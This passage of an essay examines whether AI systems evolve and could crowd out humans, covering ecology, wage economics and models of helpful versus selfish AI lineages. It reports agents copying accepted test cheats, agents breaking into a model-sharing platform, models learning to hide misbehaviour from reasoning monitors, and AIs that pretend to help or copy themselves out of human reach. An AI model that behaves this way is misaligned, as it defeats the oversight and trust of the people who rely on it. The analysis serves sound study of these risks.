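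Imitation can count as heredity, since Lewontin's conditions allow cultural inheritance. The cheat varied from agent to agent, and accepted versions spread more readily than rejected ones. But the trait didn't last. In one experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39 per cent cheated, close to the baseline. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

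So the cheating spread only briefly, among agents whose weights never changed. It could persist in later models if a developer trained them on the accepted work, but Vaid leaves open whether that would happen. The experiments also show why selection by customers is unreliable. A company that tested gpt-5.6-luna one agent at a time would see little cheating, then get a lot of it after buying a team of agents.

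Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This could mean that training can prevent models from copying cheats, but Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied them far more often than an OpenAI model did.

### What would count as feral evolution

| Case | Heritable variation? | Does it affect reproduction? | Who controls the copying? |
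|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra and Avida | Yes | Yes | The programs, inside a simulated computer |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, in the agents' code | Yes, through test scores | Researchers, through a fixed rule |
| Commercial models | Yes | Yes, through sales and developers' choices | Companies, or anyone who has the weights if they are public |
| Self-copying agents | Only between different models | Probably, but nobody has tested it over many generations | The agents, inside an experiment |
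| Hintze's tiny models | Yes | Yes | The models, inside a sealed environment |
| Cheating among agents | Briefly, through imitation | Yes, accepted cheats spread more | The agents that see it, in a setting people designed |

AI systems therefore already evolve, as dogs do under human breeding. Capable models meet all three conditions for evolution only with people's help, and the programs that meet them without help are tiny and confined. Human control is weakest over models whose weights have been published, though people still do nearly all the copying and altering of those models.

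Escaped AIs would be undergoing feral evolution only if they left descendants that differed from them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the break-in alone does not show that feral evolution has begun. An AI that spread to thousands of machines would not be evolving if every copy were identical. It could do enormous damage, but a defence that worked against one copy would probably work against them all.

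The population would first have to sustain itself. If each copying attempt succeeded a third of the time, as with the smaller Qwen, a copy would have to make more than three attempts on average before somebody removed it, or the number of copies would shrink. Investigators would then need to find differences that no human had introduced and that descendants still carried.

Investigators would also have to show that some variants were spreading because of those differences rather than by luck. One good sign would be the same change appearing and taking over in separate lineages, as happened when Hintze's twelve populations independently stopped mutating. In Avida, mutations insert every instruction equally often, so an instruction that becomes unusually common or rare can also be evidence of selection. Investigators could likewise compare the changes that escaped AIs made to their copies with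 the changes that survived. If edits that helped copies avoid removal were rare among new copies but common among old lineages, and nobody was choosing them, selection would be the most likely explanation.

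## Whether competition for resources would leave room for humans

Machines could push humans out by using the land and energy that people live on, even if the machines didn't evolve or mean any harm. About a century ago, ecologists worked out how one species does this to another, and economists have since applied similar reasoning to AI.

### Competitive exclusion

In the early 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, in tubes with a limited supply of food. Each thrived on its own. When he put them together, *P. aurelia* survived and *P. caudatum* died out, although neither attacks the other. But *P. caudatum* could live alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, which fed mostly at the bottom of the tube.

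The first result is an example of competitive exclusion, the principle that two populations cannot both persist indefinitely if the same resource limits them in the same way. The population that can maintain its numbers on the smallest supply wins, even if it isn't stronger or cleverer, because it keeps growing until too little is left for the other. *P. bursaria* escaped exclusion because it had a different niche, meaning that it lived on different resources or in different conditions.

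The niches of humans and machines overlap only in part. Machines don't eat, and people don't run on electricity, but a field can either grow wheat or hold solar panels. The mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed equations that allow for partial overlap:

d*H*/d*t* = *r*ₕ*H* × (1 − (*H* + *mM*)/*K*ₕ)

d*M*/d*t* = *r*ₘ*M* × (1 − (*M* + *hH*)/*K*ₘ)

Here *H* and *M* are the numbers of humans and machines, and the left-hand sides are their rates of change over time, *t*. Each *r* is a population's growth rate when it has plenty of room, and each *K* is the largest population the environment could support if the other population were absent. The terms *m* and *h* represent the overlap, where *m* is the room for humans that each machine takes up and *h* is the room for machines that each human takes up.

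Suppose humans alone could reach 100 units and machines alone could reach 1,000. Each machine unit takes up room for 0.05 human units, and each human unit takes up room for 0.5 machine units. Both populations stop changing when *H* = 100 − 0.05*M* and *M* = 1,000 − 0.5*H*, which gives about 51 human units and 974 machine units. The table shows what happens if only the machines' limit changes.

| Most machines the environment could support | Humans that remain | Machines that remain |
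|---|---|---|
| 500 | 77 | 462 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 974 |
| 1,500 | 26 | 1,487 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

Raising the limit doesn't make each machine more harmful, but 3,000 machines take up 150 units of human room, and humans had only 100. In general, humans can persist only if *m* × *K*ₘ is less than *K*ₕ.

Machines could exclude humans slowly. If humans grew by 2 per cent a year when they had plenty of room, a small human population facing 3,000 machines would shrink by about 1 per cent a year, halving roughly every 70 years. People might notice only high rents and small families.

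The example assumes that each machine keeps taking the same amount of room from humans. If the environment could support more machines because each one needed less, each should also take less room from us. If 3,000 machines each took 0.02 units of room, about 40 units of humans would survive. The equations also assume that both populations grow until they run out of room. People currently decide how many machines to build, but that makes a difference only if somebody is prepared to stop while building more would still be profitable.

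### Energy, land, heat and materials

So far, data centres use much less energy than human bodies do. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts and around 1.5 per cent of the world's total. A person uses about 100 watts of food energy, so 8.2 billion people need roughly 820 gigawatts, about 17 times as much.

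Feeding people also takes far more land than powering data centres. Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres, roughly a third of the Earth's land, or 0.6 hectares per person. A solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so 4,700 square kilometres of solar farms, a ten-thousandth of the area used for farming, could have powered every data centre in 2024.

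These figures are reassuring about the present, but they also show how easily machines could outbid people for land. The 0.6 hectares that feed one person could instead produce about 60 kilowatts of electricity, 600 times the power of a human body and enough to run a few dozen AI chips. Growth could also use up the spare land sooner than these figures suggest. The agency expects data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. If demand kept growing at the rate projected for 2024 to 2030, solar farms for data centres would need an area as large as all today's farmland within about 70 years of 2024. Few trends last that long, and machines could use deserts first, but with demand growing this way, most of the land would still be unused a few doublings before it ran out.

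Nuclear power would need much less land than solar panels but would add more heat, because much of the sunlight that panels absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. On standard estimates of climate sensitivity, warming the planet by 1°C takes roughly 600 terawatts of extra heat, about 30 times humanity's present energy use. Machines could tolerate heat better than crops, so warming might harm people even if machines took no farmland.

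Machines and humans compete less directly for materials. Chips, cables and solar panels consist mainly of materials people don't need for food, such as silicon, copper and glass. Fresh water is an exception in dry regions, because many data centres evaporate it for cooling.

### Would machines leave for space?

Stock expected AI to prefer space to a wet planet. Space has more energy available, since the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and AI there would not compete with humans for farmland. But getting there is expensive, and losing heat is difficult. A radiator at room temperature gives off at most about 460 watts per square metre of surface, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about a square kilometre of radiator, even if both sides faced empty space.

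If some machines left Earth, they would not necessarily make room for humans, since those that stayed could multiply and fill the planet. Tens of millions of people emigrated from Europe in the nineteenth century, yet its population roughly doubled because those who stayed kept having children.

A large enough space industry could harm people on Earth. If machines surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, they would block Earth's sunlight unless they left a gap. The gap would reduce the energy they collect by only about one part in two billion, but someone would have to decide to leave it.

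### Replicators that eat the biosphere

Living things would be a more useful resource for machines built mainly of carbon than for ordinary computers. Carbon makes up about 23 per cent of the human body by weight but only 0.03 per cent of the Earth's crust, and living tissue also contains usable energy. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Robert Freitas (2000) calculated how quickly microscopic robots could turn the biosphere into copies of themselves, which he calls ecophagy, or eating the environment.

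The time needed to reproduce would not slow self-replicating robots much. A robot of 70 million atoms that copied itself every 100 seconds could in theory convert all the available carbon in about two hours. Robots carried by the wind from a single site would need about a month to spread around the world, but an attacker who released them at 10,000 sites could cut that to six hours.

Freitas found that waste heat is a much tighter limit. The shortest time in which the robots could complete their last doubling without heating the Earth's surface above a temperature *T* is

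*t* = *E* / (4π*R*²*εσT*⁴ − *S*)

where *E* is the heat released by the last doubling, *R* is the Earth's radius, *ε* measures how well its surface radiates, *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant from the physics of radiation, and *S* is the heat arriving from the Sun. Freitas assumed that the robots would give off 100 megajoules for every kilogram they built. If they warmed the planet by only 4°C, they would need about 20 months. If they let the surface reach the boiling point of water, the last doubling would still take about 12 days.

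Robots that consumed biomass quickly would be detectable by their heat, while slower ones would leave time for a defence. Very slow ones might never outpace natural regrowth. Freitas estimated that to do so they would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass a year.

Such robots would be easier to notice than to remove. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Ralph Merkle accept that defences would take significant effort to develop and deploy. The computer scientist Bill Joy warned in 2000 that a protective shield of nanomachines might attack the biosphere, much as an immune system can attack the body. But nobody has built anything like these robots, and Freitas thought they were very unlikely to arise solely by accident, whereas a machine economy could gradually buy up farmland without them.

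### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living

Machines that obeyed every law could still outbid people for food. Salib and Goldstein base their hopes for peaceful trade on comparative advantage, which shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that either gains enough to live on.

Suppose a person can earn $1 a day working for machines, and machines would pay $3 a day to rent the land that grows that person's food. A farmer would have to charge at least $3 a day for the food, or renting the land to machines would be more profitable. The machines gain from the person's work, and the person is better off with the job than without it, but still starves because $1 a day doesn't buy enough food.

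If the worker owns the land, they can grow their own food on it and still earn 1 a day. They are just as safe if the rent rises to 30, because the value of their land rises with the price of food. But a pension of 5 a day would cover the shortfall only until rent went above 6. Owning part of the scarce resource therefore protects people better than a fixed income does.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how an economy could reach this point. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human workers in every task. The essay starts from a standard formula for output:

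*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

*L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1 and measure how much each input matters. AGI can add to labour and capital, but nobody can make much more land. If *c*, the exponent on land, is 0.1, doubling both labour and capital lowers wages by about 7 per cent, and ten doublings halve them. Wages stay level only if *A* rises by about 7 per cent with each doubling.

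In an economy where only humans work, wages can't stay below what workers need to survive, because starvation would shrink the workforce and eventually push pay back up. If machines can do all the work, the workforce can keep growing while people starve, and the lower limit on wages becomes the cost of running a machine.

Epoch AI accepts that better technology could keep wages high for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever. Even productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that progress must end eventually, but it doesn't show whether people now alive will see wages collapse. The essay's guess is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

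### Hanson's growth model

Hanson had already modelled the effect of machine workers before he wrote about a world of ems. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), machines can both help human workers and replace them. With his illustrative numbers, output is

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.25 × *K*^0.5 × *M*^0.02

where *M* is now ordinary computers and *L* is human labour plus the labour of any machines intelligent enough to do human jobs. At first such machines cost too much to be worth building. Computers then make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person.

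Once intelligent machines become worth building, investors keep adding them until a worker earns no more than the cost of a computer that does the same work. From then on, wages fall with the price of computers, which Hanson assumed would halve every two years. Over 20 years, a wage of $200 a day would fall to about 20 cents, while total output would rise about 8,000-fold because the economy would grow at a rate of 45 per cent a year instead of 4.3 per cent.

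People could therefore become much richer while their wages collapsed, provided they kept a steady share of the capital. But wages could keep rising if wealthy people insisted on having humans perform some services. If such work kept an exponent of 0.05, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages would grow with it.

The change could come quickly. In a version where computers take over jobs gradually, their share of job types rises from a quarter to three quarters in four years. This assumes that output per person grows by 22 per cent a year and that the human advantage over computers is three times as large in the later jobs as in the earlier ones.

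Hanson called his estimates conservative, but the growth would soon run into the physical limits described above. If energy use rose as fast as output, it would reach 600 terawatts in less than eight years. He also cited an earlier projection from historical trends that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025. The economy still grows by only about 3 per cent a year, which is evidence against the projected date but not against the model's prediction about wages once machines can do nearly every job cheaply.

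### Korinek's rival populations

Economists usually treat people as the beneficiaries of production and machines as tools. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), Anton Korinek instead treats both as entities that do work and absorb resources that maintain them and increase their numbers. UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* quotes him calling this "an evolutionary view of humanity and AI".

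His model resembles Lotka and Volterra's, except that machines can also enlarge the supply of goods. In its simplest form, people and machines work with a fixed resource *T*, such as land. Suppose a machine does three times as much work as a person, and each needs 1 unit of output to keep going. With land accounting for a third of production, output is

*Y* = *T*^(1/3) × (*H* + 3*M*)^(2/3)

If *T* is 100, the land can support 100 people and no machines, 200 people and 200 machines, or 900 machines and no people. The technology is the same in all three cases, which differ in who gets the surplus.

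The second arrangement supports the largest possible human population, because machines get only their upkeep and people get everything else. Even then, a person's wage covers only a third of the cost of living, and rent on the land covers the rest. Without that rent, they would be in the same position as the worker who earns 1 and needs 3.

With these numbers, a machine helps in this way only if it does more than 1.5 times as much work as a person for the same upkeep. Below that point it uses more than it adds, so each extra machine leaves room for fewer people.

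Korinek then asks what happens as machines keep improving. Human wages and numbers both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- **Humans keep all the surplus.** AIs would have no property rights of their own. This is the opposite of what Salib and Goldstein recommend.
- **AIs don't want the scarce resources that people need.** This is the ecologist's separate niche, and it would require machines to have no use for farmland or for the energy that goes into producing food.
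- **AIs can't do without human labour.** People would have to be essential for making something that AIs themselves need. Full automation would end this.

Korinek argues that an economy could carry on even if humans couldn't afford to buy anything, because machines can produce for machines, and calls it a fallacy to think otherwise. A chip maker can sell to a robot maker, which can sell robots to mines and chip factories. In a later talk, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek suggested guaranteeing everyone a subsistence income, reserving some resources for humans, or steering technology in a better direction. The worked example with land supports reserving resources, since a reserved field goes on producing food however much machines would pay for it.

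### Wages after full automation

In recent work, researchers agree much more about labour's share of income than about wages. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, ties wages to the cost of the computing power that could replace a worker. If replacing a worker would take $50 of computing, an employer would pay the worker up to $50. Wages don't fall to zero, since computing power is never free, but they stop rising with the economy.

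In Restrepo's account, machines would eventually take over what he calls bottleneck work, such as producing energy, because the economy can't keep growing unless that work grows too. People might keep some jobs, such as those in hospitality or live entertainment, which machines could do but which might never be worth the computing power. Even so, labour's share of income would approach zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could one day reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁸ each would add less than a trillionth of a trillionth to that.

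Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This argument works if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the zone also needs land and energy, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. He replies that wages and rents together would still be at least as high as before. That would help workers who own land, but those who pay rent could still end up worse off.

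Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, are much less sure that workers would benefit. They point out that AI would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, space and energy as well as for labour. They also note that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. But they think some work will keep its value because a human does it. Sport, for example, would lose much of its appeal without human struggle.

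Such exceptions may help very few people. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labour's share of income will probably approach zero, and that even if a few top entertainers kept that share up, typical wages could still become a tiny fraction of total income. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes the last stage as a race between two effects of AI, which keeps reducing the range of tasks that need people but makes people more productive at the tasks that remain. Labour income depends on both effects and on how productive the surrounding economy is.

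Cheap goods wouldn't necessarily make land affordable either. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) finds that automation raises the rent on scarce resources exactly when it reduces total spending on automated goods. Suppose households spend 60 on those goods and 40 on a fixed supply of housing, and automation then cuts the price of the goods by 90 per cent. If people buy three times as many goods, they spend 18 on them, and competition for housing can push its cost up to 82. If they buy ten times as many, they still spend 60, and rents don't change.

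So a great deal depends on what people own. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that wages may fall below subsistence but expect most people to be vastly better off, because they will have other income, such as from investments. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, about 25 per cent of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. Poorer households with assets mostly own houses, whose value comes largely from the building or from being near other people. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might be a better investment if machines ever competed for the land.

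### The comparison with horses

The decline of working horses is a common analogy for humans competing with machines. Better carriages and roads at first made horses more useful, and then cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses always had a comparative advantage in some job, the one where they were least inferior to machines. But their work was no longer worth their feed, which had once taken up around a quarter of American cropland.

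The comparison with horses is good evidence that a worker's value can fall below the cost of keeping that worker alive. It is much weaker evidence that humans would die out, because horses owned nothing and could not vote. People who own property could live off it even if nobody wanted their labour, and voters might tax the machines that replaced them. Horses also didn't decide how many foals to have. Their numbers fell largely because owners bred fewer of them and sent others to slaughter.

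Several million horses live in the United States, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them. If humans had no property or political power, they would need machines, or the machines' owners, to be similarly fond of them. Property and voting rights would protect humans better, but only while courts and governments uphold those rights. The quarter of Americans who own nothing would have to rely on their votes alone.

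## When selection would favour machines that help humans

Hendrycks argued mostly in words, not mathematics, that competition would favour selfish AIs. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in April 2023 in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on Marginal Revolution. He asked why Hendrycks had reached such an extreme conclusion without a mathematical model, when biology and economics are full of them. Cowen wanted any model to include two simple ideas. The first is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The second is that people can make an AI's rewards depend on its work, as employers do with staff. If AIs did no useful work, people might stop investing in them.

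Harris took up the first idea by letting people decide which AIs reproduce, but his model has no human population that can grow or shrink. Lo and Zhao (2026), two finance researchers at MIT, added such a population in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They start from Butler's guess that machines would treat us kindly because they depended on us, and work out when natural selection would make it true.

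### Insurance against a shared failure

In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage consists of many AI instances, each using a fixed amount of computing power. In every cycle of training and deployment, some instances help humans, for example by providing public health services, and the rest spend everything they earn on making more copies. Helping leaves an instance with less to spend on copies. The share of instances that help is heritable, so lineages with different shares can compete. The lineages don't need to care about people or plan to cooperate.

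Machines that help humans make humanity richer, and a richer humanity can build more data centres. If those data centres will run any AI, lineages that never helped benefit just as much as those that did. Suppose one lineage's help lets every lineage make 10 per cent more copies, but helping reduces the number of copies it makes of itself by 5 per cent. It then grows more slowly than its rivals, so its share of the population falls every cycle. Machines could therefore depend on humans completely and still evolve to do nothing for them.

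Helping humans can spread among machines only if the lineages that help gain something the others don't. Lo and Zhao point to human help in recovering from a disaster. Instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault or power shortage can stop them all at once. If humans then restore the instances that helped and neglect the rest, helping insures a lineage against such failures.

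Suppose that helping reduces an instance's growth by 5 per cent in each normal cycle, that a failure strikes in 2 per cent of cycles, and that humans fully restore every instance that helped and no others. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure wipes it out. A lineage in which every instance helps survives intact but grows 5 per cent less in each normal cycle. If only 40 per cent of instances help, the lineage grows 2 per cent less in each normal cycle and keeps 40 per cent of its instances after each failure. After 98 normal cycles and two failures, it would be more than three times as large as the lineage in which every instance helped.

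*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. If every copy puts the task first, the lineage dies out the first time its environment rewards obeying the rule instead.

### How much helping would evolve

If humans restore AIs after failures but give them no other reward, the helpful share that grows fastest in the long run is

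*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*a*/*h*)/*r*

Here *p* is the chance of a failure in any cycle, and *c* is the fraction of its resources that an instance gives up by helping. The accuracy of human targeting is *s*, meaning that humans restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. The quantity *r* = 2*s* − 1 is 1 when humans judge perfectly and 0 when they guess. After a failure, human restoration gives an instance *h* copies, and the lineage's own backup systems give it *a* copies. The share is 0 if the formula gives a value below 0 or if humans only guess, and it is 1 if the formula gives a value above 1.

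The first term is the value of the insurance, which is higher when failures are common and helping takes few resources. The second term subtracts for restoration of instances that never helped, and the third for what the lineage can restore by itself. The results below use *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.05.

| Accuracy of human targeting | Self-restoration as a share of human restoration | Share of instances that help |
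|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0% | 0.28 |
| 75% | 0% | 0 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.03 |
| 100% | 41% | 0 |

In this model, machines could stop being kind to humans much sooner than Butler expected, when they can still do less than half of the work humans do to restore them. Modest errors and modest independence also do far more damage together than either does alone.

A lineage could become more independent of humans by making its own backups. In the example, an instance uses 5 per cent of its resources to help humans, who fully restore it in return. If equally good backups took less than that, selection would favour lineages that made their own and stopped helping altogether. Growth in the AI population could have the same effect if human engineers could rescue only a limited number of instances, because each instance would get less help and its own backups would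 matter more. This limit wouldn't apply to a software patch, which can repair every copy at once.

### Paying for help

Humans could also reward helpful AIs between disasters, for example with extra hardware or money. Suppose the reward is worth a fraction *B* of the copies an instance would normally make. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours lineages in which every instance helps, provided that

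*rB* ≥ *c*

The condition for selection to favour helpful machines resembles Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with how accurately humans target rewards in place of kinship. If humans are 90 per cent accurate and helping lowers a machine's fitness by 5 per cent, a reward of 6.25 per cent is enough for selection to favour helping, however rare failures are.

Regular rewards are close to what Cowen had in mind and are probably more promising than insurance. Customers already pay for useful AI every day, whereas Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures from which to estimate *p*. But customers reward what is useful to them, while in the model all humans want the same kind of help. An AI that served its owner well and harmed everyone else could also be rewarded, which was one of Hendrycks's worries.

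### Why some help may not be enough

Selection favours the helpful share that is best for the AI lineage, which may be too low for humans. Lo and Zhao describe human population growth per generation as

growth = *g* + *E* × (*f* × *b* − (1 − *f*) × *d*)

where *g* is the growth rate without AI, *b* measures the benefit of helpful activity, and *d* measures the harm done by the rest. *E* is humanity's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of machines per person. Unlike the Lotka–Volterra equations for competing species, this one allows machines to help people as well as crowd them out.

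Suppose that humanity would grow by about 10 per cent a generation without AI, so *g* is 0.1, and that *b* and *d* are both 0.5. With a helpful share of 0.4, the part in brackets is 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1. The human population then grows while *E* is below 1, but shrinks by about 10 per cent a generation when *E* is 2. Humanity could therefore grow alongside a small AI population and decline as the same kind of AI became more common.

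If exposure can rise without limit, the helpful share must be at least *d*/(*b* + *d*) to prevent this, which is 0.5 here. If helpful activity did twice as much good as other activity did harm, a share of one third would be enough, so humans would do well at 0.4. Nobody has measured *b* or *d*. Lo and Zhao assume that AI activity which doesn't help humans harms them, although an AI that copied itself on spare hardware might do very little harm.

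Butler's guess is more accurate when machines can't restore themselves at all. As the human population shrinks, it can repair fewer machines, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. Exposure then falls, and humans can recover. In the model, the decline still harms the people who live through it, but such machines can't drive humanity to extinction if exposure has an upper limit and human repair capacity shrinks with the human population.

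Machines that can restore themselves and multiply without us remove that protection, and the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which a larger human population could offer more restoration, which favoured more help from the machines. In one run, five failures in the first human generation held the machines back long enough for human growth and AI helpfulness to reinforce each other. Another run from the same starting point had only one failure, the machines multiplied faster, and the human population fell towards zero. In 52 per cent of 1,000 runs, the share of helpful machines rose high enough within ten human generations to secure human growth.

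### Who would do the checking?

To reward helpful AI, people must make the effort to find out which AIs are helpful. If everyone benefits equally, those who leave the checking to others get the same benefit without the effort. Lo and Zhao model careful and careless people as two hereditary types, and find that when the benefits are fully shared, the careful ones die out and AI then stops helping.

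Careful people can survive if they keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people are careful at the start. In the example with *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.05, suppose that some people judge perfectly and the rest guess. More than 55 per cent must be careful before selection favours any helping, even from AIs that can't restore themselves. Below that level, checking leaves careful people worse off because they gain nothing from it.

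Natural selection among people seems too slow to settle this, since it works over many human generations and AI development cycles last months. People also didn't need to evolve a taste for food inspection before paying for inspectors through taxes. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on heredity. A company that skips an expensive audit of its AI saves money immediately, while much of the harm may fall on others.

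### Penalties that reward pretence

Humans could instead punish unhelpful AIs by restricting their copying. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI. One ignores human wishes, one helps, one only pretends to help, and one escapes by copying itself where humans can't stop it. In their example, helping reduces the number of copies an AI leaves by 10 per cent, pretending by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. Human evaluators misjudge both helpful and unhelpful AIs 10 per cent of the time, but a pretender always fools them. The table shows how many copies each type leaves for every 100 that an unhelpful AI would leave if there were no penalty.

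| Reduction in copying as a penalty | Unhelpful | Helpful | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 |
| 30% | 73 | 87 | 85 | 80 |
| 90% | 19 | 82 | 85 | 80 |

Selection favours real help only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. If the penalty is milder, AIs do better by ignoring humans and taking the punishment. If it is harsher, pretending to help does better, because evaluators sometimes punish helpful AIs by mistake but don't punish pretenders. Halving the error rate to 5 per cent would remove the upper limit, so in this example better evaluation helps more than harsher punishment. But if pretending took fewer resources than helping, no penalty would favour real help.

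There is some evidence that pressure to behave well can teach machines to only appear to do so. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. They learned this through training, not competition between lineages, but the penalty had the same weakness, since it applied only to what the evaluators could see.

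Even a well-judged penalty works only while it lasts. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 AI cycles fit into one human generation at today's pace. If controls ended and humans then supported all AIs alike, a wholly helpful lineage would typically shrink relative to an unhelpful rival. If helping reduced reproduction by 5 per cent per cycle, the helpful lineage's relative size would typically fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 cycles.

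### How far to trust the numbers

Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts. To see how much depends on the inputs, they drew 400,000 combinations of values from wide ranges, with no regular rewards and no self-restoration. The helpful share was high enough to sustain humans in only 2.4 per cent of them. Adding a reward worth 20 per cent of an instance's normal copies raised this to 36.4 per cent. Using more favourable ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and the required share, with no reward, raised it to 99.7 per cent. These figures show that the insurance works only in fairly special conditions, but they aren't probabilities of human survival, because Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration.

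The insurance also requires instances of one lineage to behave differently from one another. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that copies may act together, and calculate what happens if they always do. A lineage then can't insure itself by having 40 per cent of its instances help, so selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.05, no helping evolves at 90 per cent accuracy, even without self-restoration. At perfect accuracy, self-restoration at about 9 per cent of human capacity is enough to eliminate helping, compared with 41 per cent when instances act independently. Relying on instances to behave differently is a serious weakness, because copies of the same model often behave similarly.

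Most of the results assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours. In simulations of the period after human control ends, the adjustment typically took 12 to 45 human generations. One population still looked very helpful in the first generation, although it was heading for a share of 0.20, below the third that humans needed in that example. AIs that redesign themselves might change much sooner. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* finds that directed redesign reaches a demanding target in fewer generations than inherited learning, which takes fewer than selection alone, provided that learning is fast enough.

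Lo and Zhao also accept that they leave out much of what companies and institutions do, and that a more capable AI might foresee selection pressures or influence the people who judge it. Their equation for human growth is also simple, with no explicit limit on land or energy, so when humans and machines coexist in the main version of the model, both populations grow forever. A helpful AI population could still face the shortages that make competitive exclusion possible.

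### Coexistence without competing lineages

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models humans and AI as partners that supply each other's needs. AI offers people memory, prediction and physical help, while people provide data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. The paper's simulations track human wellbeing, AI development, the strength of governance, and conflict. Of 1,225 starting points with different levels of AI development and governance, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI, and 7 per cent to a lasting state in which the partnership brought little benefit. Domination mostly followed when AI was already highly developed at the start.

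These percentages depend on the chosen equations and starting points, and Chakraborty doesn't present them as real-world estimates. The model also has no competing lineages, so it can't show a selfish AI displacing a helpful one. Chakraborty assumes a mutually beneficial partnership and asks whether it would be stable, whereas Lo and Zhao ask whether helpfulness would evolve and last.

Both models nevertheless suggest that human control can be too strong as well as too weak. On Chakraborty's index of coexistence, moderate governance scored 0.99, no governance 0.32 and excessive governance 0.35. Excessive governance prevented domination but held back AI development that would have benefited people. In Lo and Zhao's model, harsh penalties fail because they favour AIs that only pretend to help.

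## Whether the competition could be stopped or steered

Lo and Zhao's rewards, like the safeguards Hendrycks recommends, work only if somebody can apply them to every serious competitor. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that if nobody can, competition might slowly remove everything people care about, even though no one wanted that, and that only a single authority over all the competitors could prevent it.

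### How competition could empty the world

Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploads. Engineers learn to split minds into modules, for example one for arithmetic and another for language, and to connect modules that came from different people. An upload that rents the best arithmetic module does its accounts more cheaply than one that does its own sums, so uploads that keep all their abilities gradually lose out to those that don't. Eventually there might be a rich economy of modules with no one in it who feels anything. Bostrom doesn't object to minds made of silicon, but he fears that nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth.

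In his second scenario, the workers stay conscious but never have fun. Humans enjoy music, friendship and play because these tastes helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Among minds that can copy themselves, the most successful might be those that do dull work without a break.

Bostrom thinks we have so far escaped being held to subsistence incomes because human nature hasn't adapted to modern conditions. Couples in rich countries could raise far more children than they do, but they want other things, and babies take years to grow up. The economy has therefore grown faster than the population. Uploads could double their numbers in days and, as in Hanson's world of ems, drive incomes down to subsistence unless something limited the copying. Settling space wouldn't solve the problem, because even colonists travelling at the speed of light couldn't add territory exponentially.

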